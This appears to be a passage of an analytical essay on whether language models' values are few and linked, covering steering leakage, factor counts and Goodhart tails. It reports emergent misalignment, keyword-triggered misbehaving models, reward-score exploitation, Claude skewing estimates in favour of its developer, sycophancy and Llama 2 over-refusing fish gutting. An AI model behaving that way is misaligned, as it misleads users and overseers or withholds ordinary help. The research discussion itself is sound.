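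*Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much steering a model towards one of the ten basic values also affects the others. If steering towards power raises power by 20 percentage points and steering towards achievement raises power by 10, the leakage from achievement to power is 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, the average leakage was 0.673 with an existing steering method and 0.402 with a new method that adjusts only a small share of the neurons in each layer. Most of the leakage that remained with the new method was between values in the same broad group.

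The measure behind the 0.673 figure counts increases and ignores decreases, so random fluctuations alone would give a positive average. It also divides by the effect of steering a value directly, which inflates the ratio for values such as power and conformity that the existing method barely moved. The figure therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of every steering effect carries over to every other value. Stronger effects on the target value may explain part of the new method's advantage. For example, it raised achievement from 6% to 52%, while the existing method reached 28%. Even so, a method that moves the target further with the same effect on other values is more selective, so some of the apparent link between values comes from the steering method.

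Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, tried to cancel the side effects mathematically. They used questions about climate change and four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and ethics towards the future. They found a steering direction for each value by comparing the model's activations when it answered as someone who emphasises that value with its activations under a neutral prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 with one another. Directions from probes that detect whether a question involves each value had cosines below 0.20. The same four values can therefore look tightly linked or nearly independent depending on how the directions are measured, and the instruction-following component that Han and colleagues found may account for some of the difference.

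The correction works as follows. Suppose that two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.8. A push of 1 along the first also moves the activations 0.8 along the second. If researchers instead add 2.78 times the first direction and subtract 2.22 times the second, the movement is

- along the first: 2.78 − 0.8 × 2.22 ≈ 1;
- along the second: 0.8 × 2.78 − 2.22 ≈ 0.

For more values, the multipliers come from inverting the table of cosines. Pan and colleagues tested the correction on Llama 3.2 3B with 200 questions. A second language model judged whether the steered or the unsteered answer put more emphasis on each value, so 50% means no change:

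| Steering | Target value | Other values | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

Without the correction, the other values stayed near 50% on average, despite the large overlap between the directions. Overlap inside the network is therefore an unreliable guide to how much a model's answers will change. The correction helped mainly by lowering the other values, which accounts for about 6.5 of the 8.1 points gained. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, so more emphasis on social justice may have left less room for economics. That would be a trade-off in the text rather than a link between the model's values. Telling the model to emphasise the target value had a net effect of 16.9 points, about the same as the corrected steering.

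### What correlated movement can show

Values that move together under one push form a single degree of freedom only if every possible push moves them in the same ratio. In the example with a cosine of 0.8, ordinary steering moves both values, but a different push moves one and leaves the other alone. Such a push exists as long as no direction is an exact linear combination of the others. Pan and colleagues' correction still gave a net effect of 17.8 points with 12 directions, even though some of them were nearly linear combinations of the rest.

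Separating closely linked values takes more force, however. With two directions at a cosine of c, the shortest push that moves the activations by 1 along one and by 0 along the other has a length of

1 / √(1 − c²).

If the directions for two values have a cosine of 0.8, changing one value without changing the other takes a push 1.7 times as large as it would if the directions were perpendicular. At a cosine of 0.99, the push must be 7.1 times as large, which could ruin the model's writing before it separates the values. Two values can therefore be independent in principle and still tend to move together when a developer changes one of them by ordinary methods.

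Training can produce the same kind of link. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained further on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The effect largely disappears if the training data present the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent matters more than the code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the spread to a small set of directions that exist before the harmful training and that four unrelated training topics share. Removing these directions from the activations during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to a model without the harmful training produced rates of up to 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues reached rates of up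 to 62% by steering single features. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026) reports that activations at three locations in one such model can partly replace those in another trained on different data. The spread is uneven, though, and in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could predict how badly a model would do on particular questions from its activations before the narrow training. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), other researchers have trained models that misbehave only when certain keywords or contexts appear, and have argued that models learn the broad change because it is easier than the narrow one. If so, many values move together here because a model can fit the training data more easily by shifting towards a villainous character than by making a narrower change that would also fit.

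## Whether few factors mean few degrees of freedom

If models' values really depended on a few factors, a developer might have only a few things to get right. That inference needs three premises:

1. A few factors account for most of the variation in models' expressed values.
2. Those factors cover the values that matter.
3. The number of factors equals the number of things about a model's values that a developer must get right independently.

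Few people argue directly for or against inferring few degrees of freedom from few factors. Researchers who extract factors mostly use them to describe or compare models, or to predict their behaviour. The explicit arguments come from related debates about whether human values have few dimensions and why training a model on one kind of bad behaviour leads to other kinds.

### What a factor count leaves out

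At least one large data set does have a few dominant factors. For m unrelated scores and n models, chance alone gives a participation ratio of roughly

m(n − 1) / (m + n).

Plisiecki and colleagues had 45 scores for each of 50 models. If the scores were uncorrelated, the ratio would be about 23. It was about 4, so the scores must share a lot of variance.

Small studies provide weaker evidence. Twelve models give at most 11 components, because the analysis uses each model's difference from the average of all 12, and any 11 of those differences determine the last. If the 12 models differed independently on 300 values, the formula would give a ratio of 10.6. Parallel analysis would usually keep no factors, because independent values produce eigenvalues like those of random data. A low factor count is therefore evidence of linked values only if the factors also explain much of the variance.

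The number of factors also depends on which questions are asked. Suppose that models differ independently on 12 values, and that a questionnaire has ten items on each of two values and one item on each of the other ten. If items about the same value are perfectly correlated, the eigenvalues are 10, 10 and ten 1s. The first two components explain 67% of the variance, the participation ratio is about 4.3, and the usual eigenvalue rule keeps two factors. With ten items on every value, the same models would show 12 equal factors.

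Developers also care about things that standard questionnaires leave out. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, started from 211 values that other researchers had extracted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They kept 66 that were concrete, distinct and testable. These include fixing only the code a user asked about, using neutral words for political subjects, and preferring reversible actions, none of which has an obvious place on the Schwartz circle.

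The factor count also leaves out values that all models share. Suppose that a developer must get 300 values right, and that today's models agree on 290 of them and differ on the other ten along three factors. The factor count would be three, but if the developer had an independent 99% chance of getting each of the 290 shared values right, the chance of getting all 290 right would be only about 5%.

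That figure is probably too pessimistic. If 50 separately trained models all got the 290 values right, another model trained in a similar way probably would too. After 50 successes and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a model gets at least one value wrong is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 6%. This assumes that the values the models agree on are the right ones and that the models are independent cases, which is doubtful when developers use similar data and methods. Agreement is evidence that current methods can easily meet a requirement, but it doesn't remove the requirement.

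If models' utilities keep converging, factor counts will describe smaller and smaller differences, but readers won't be able to tell from the counts alone. Dividing every difference between models by ten divides every eigenvalue by 100 and leaves the participation ratio unchanged. The ratio can even rise as models become more alike. For example, it is about 4.4 when the eigenvalues are 4, 2, 1.2 and seven of 0.4. If the three largest shrank to 0.4, the models would differ less, but the ratio would rise to 10.

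### Coherence is not simplicity

A model whose choices fit one utility function might seem to have simple values. One way to check is to count the bits (yes-or-no answers) needed to write its preferences down. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* form 124,750 pairs, so arbitrary answers to all of them would take 124,750 bits. A strict ordering of 500 outcomes is one of 500! possibilities, and recording it takes

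log₂(500!) ≈ 3,770 bits.

Coherence therefore shortens the description by a factor of 33, but thousands of bits remain. It doesn't favour any of the roughly 10¹¹³⁴ possible orderings, since none contains a cycle. As Mazeika and colleagues note, coherent preferences determine a utility function only up to changes that preserve the order.

Common sense about good and bad outcomes would also leave most of the ordering undetermined. If every model sorted the 500 outcomes into the same five equal tiers, from terrible to wonderful, the sorting would account for about 1,140 bits. The order within the tiers would account for the other 2,620 or so, about 70% of the total.

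The true description could be much shorter. If each utility were a weighted sum of ten features, such as lives saved, the whole ordering could be described with ten eight-bit weights, or 80 bits, plus the bits needed to define the features. Measures of coherence can't detect this, because the fitted model gives every outcome its own utility. Researchers could test for it by fitting a formula with a few features to the utilities of some outcomes and checking how well it predicts the rest.

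The description could also be longer. Utilities that predict 94% of a model's picks mispredict about 7,500 of the 124,750 pairs. If those exceptions were stable and scattered at random, recording them would take about 41,000 bits, over ten times as many as the ordering takes. Many of them are probably noise between outcomes of similar utility and wouldn't need to be recorded, but the changes between writing tasks suggest that some are systematic.

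### How much a small remainder costs

A developer could reasonably ignore the remainder if it made little difference to what a model chooses. Suppose that a few factors capture 81% of the variance in how good the available options are. A measure built from them then correlates at 0.9 with true value. If everything is normally distributed, the best of a million options is about 4.9 standard deviations better than average. Picking the option with the highest measured value gains

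0.9 × 4.9 ≈ 4.4

standard deviations, or 90% of what is possible. On these assumptions, the missing factors cost little even under strong selection.

This result may not hold if the errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. For example, if the errors follow a Student's t distribution with shape parameter 3, scaled to keep the correlation at 0.9, the largest of a million errors is typically about 30 times the standard deviation of true value. The option with the highest measured value then almost always ranks first because of a huge error, and the expected gain falls from 4.4 standard deviations to about 0.1. With only ten options, the same distribution would reduce the expected gain only slightly, because errors that large would almost never occur.

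Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They treated a measured score as true value plus an independent error and considered only options that score above some threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected true value grows without limit if the errors have sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper bound. If the errors have heavy tails and true value has much lighter ones, the expected true value falls back to the average of all options.

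They also studied a common safeguard in training, a penalty for moving too far from the original model's outputs. When errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high score while barely changing its outputs and without becoming more useful. It can do this by very rarely giving answers that are scored far too high.

Kwa and colleagues then tested reward models, which rate answers during training. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, and a search for texts with extreme scores found none high enough to cause the problem. This is reassuring, but the tests covered only two fairly small reward models. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of true value.

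That doubt matters because an optimiser can create trade-offs that random options rarely contain. Suppose ten goods compete for a fixed budget and the value of a future is the product of their amounts, but a measure multiplies only nine of them. If the logarithms of the amounts vary independently with equal variance across random options, the logarithm of the measure correlates with that of true value at √0.9, or about 0.95. But an optimiser that maximises the measure will spend nothing on the tenth good, which makes the true value zero.

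If value is instead the sum of the square roots of the amounts, the same mistake reduces it by only 5%. Dividing the budget evenly among nine goods gives a total of 3, compared with 3.16 for all ten. So how much value is lost when a factor is missing depends on whether the other goods can make up for it, and the share of variance that the main factors explain doesn't show whether they can. "Value is Fragile" assumes that they can't when it warns about a future with one thing missing.

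### Values that succeed or fail together

The best case for the inference doesn't require that a few numbers describe all of a model's values. It requires only that training tends to get many values right or wrong together. Suppose that a developer has a 99% chance of getting each of 300 values right, and that success on each depends on a normally distributed score. The table shows what happens as the correlation between those scores increases:

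| Correlation | Chance that all 300 are right | Number of independent values with the same chance | Average number wrong when any are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 300 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 34% | 110 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 43 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 93% | 7 | 43 |
| 1 | 99% | 1 | 300 |

At any correlation below 1, the model still has 300 values that could differ separately. But a correlation of 0.5 makes getting all of them right 13 times as likely as it would be if they were independent. The argument that 300 requirements mean almost certain failure therefore requires the values to be independent as well as numerous. The expected number of mistakes is still three in every row, so a stronger correlation makes failures less common but larger.

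Training on human text could produce such correlations, because learning which values tend to occur in the same people helps a model predict what they write. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible example. Steering a model along one of two cultural axes consistently moved it along the other, and the two axes correlate at 0.474 across countries in the World Values Survey. At that correlation, each axis explains only about 22% of the variance in the other.

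Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that training changes values together. They trained separate copies of four base models on single values, using either pairs of better and worse answers or synthetic examples. They then tested each copy on all 66 values, in 11,188 scenarios where two values recommend different actions. If training on one value raises the score for another from a to b, the spillover is

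(b − a) / (1 − a),

the share of the remaining gap that the training closed. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, gives 0.5. For a fall, the formula divides by a instead.

The researchers tried to predict these spillovers for 49 trained values. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between directions in the models' activations had a correlation of 0.45, while the maximum for any symmetric measure of similarity was about 0.89. The pattern of similarities was also much the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. So the links are not peculiar to one model, but a developer can't reliably guess them from the values' descriptions.

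Related values may also make one another more stable. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated those values into the conversation. Models were more likely to return to their trained values when the values in the set had more similar internal directions (a correlation of 0.43).

In emergent misalignment, the broad change is also more stable and efficient than the narrow one, according to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. The same may hold for good behaviour. *some generalizations of emergent misalignment* reports preliminary results in which training on good answers about bioethics also improved answers about environmental policy.

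Ye, Zhang and colleagues came close to testing this inference. They trained a model towards a target of five numbers, one for each of their factors, with Risk-Taking set lower and the other four set higher. It scored slightly better than a model trained towards ten Schwartz values, at −1.26 against −1.40 for harmlessness and 2.16 against 2.13 for helpfulness. But the reward depended on ValueLlama's judgment of what each answer expressed, so most of the information about what the factors mean came from ValueLlama. Harmlessness and helpfulness are also broad scores that would miss most narrow mistakes.

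A similar objection applies to the most explicit argument that alignment needs few dimensions. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post about human values, uses a formula by Abbeel and Ng for learning someone's goals from examples of their behaviour. If the goals depend on k features, a sufficient number of examples is

2k ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²,

where ε is the tolerated error, δ is the chance of failure and γ describes how far ahead the person plans. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this gives about 120 million examples for 10 features and 21 billion for 1,000. The post concludes that learning 1,000-dimensional values would be hopeless. But the formula gives a number of examples that is enough, and a learner might need far fewer.

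In the comments, one reader cites emergent misalignment as evidence that values are low-dimensional, because a single direction in a model's activations can control many kinds of bad behaviour. Another replies that a model probably also has only one direction for "elephant", yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction works because the rest of the network already contains the concept.

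Both commenters may be right. If pre-training has already built a good concept of goodness, a developer may need only a small adjustment to make the model follow it, even if describing the concept would take millions of bits. Whether that adjustment is enough depends on how accurate the concept is and how firmly the model follows it.

### Whether the links would last

If Anyone Builds It's *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a web page accompanying a book on superintelligent AI, accepts the correlation but rejects the optimistic conclusion drawn from it. It calls the result slightly encouraging and says it makes fairly weak AIs more useful. But it argues that a model's "goodness" direction probably differs from real goodness, for instance by giving too much weight to social consensus, and that a superintelligence pushing hard in that direction would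 expose the difference. It adds that a model can have a concept of goodness without that concept reliably controlling what the model does.

The argument about strong optimisation has the same structure as the calculation with a million options. The argument is persuasive if errors have heavy tails or goods can't replace one another, and much weaker otherwise. The page doesn't establish which is the case, but it gives an example of a general tendency going wrong. Llama 2 refused, on ethical grounds, to explain how to gut a fish.

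Links between values don't always help, either. Liu and colleagues cite Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic and more often wrong. A developer who trained a model to be kinder, expecting its other good values to improve too, would have made it less honest.

The correlations can also depend on how people use a model. *Value Entanglement* (2026) describes tests in which models' ratings of different kinds of good, such as moral and economic value, were correlated when they should not have been. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the correlation was still significant in 0 of 11 models on one data set and 4 of 19 on another. If reasoning can remove a link between judgments, new training methods might remove links between values, including useful ones.

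Better control over one value would weaken its observed correlations with others. Suppose that two values correlate at 0.9 across today's models, and that developers learn to set the first so precisely that its standard deviation falls to a fifth of its current size. If the second still depends on the first in the same way, the correlation drops to 0.38. Most of the remaining variation in the second value then doesn't come from the first, so controlling the first can't remove it. The single dominant factor seen today could therefore split into several smaller ones without any change in how the values are connected.

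Factor studies don't measure the correlation that matters most for the table of 300 values, which is the correlation between mistakes made while aiming at one target. They compare models whose developers may have wanted different things. Researchers could measure that correlation by training many models towards the same target from different starting points and checking which mistakes occur together.

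Some mistakes are clearly narrow. Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who co-discovered emergent misalignment, describes a test in which Claude estimated how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, its developer, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Evans thinks current alignment is impressive but far from reliable enough for much more capable systems. But he also thinks that training good behaviour in a narrow area may lead to good behaviour more broadly.
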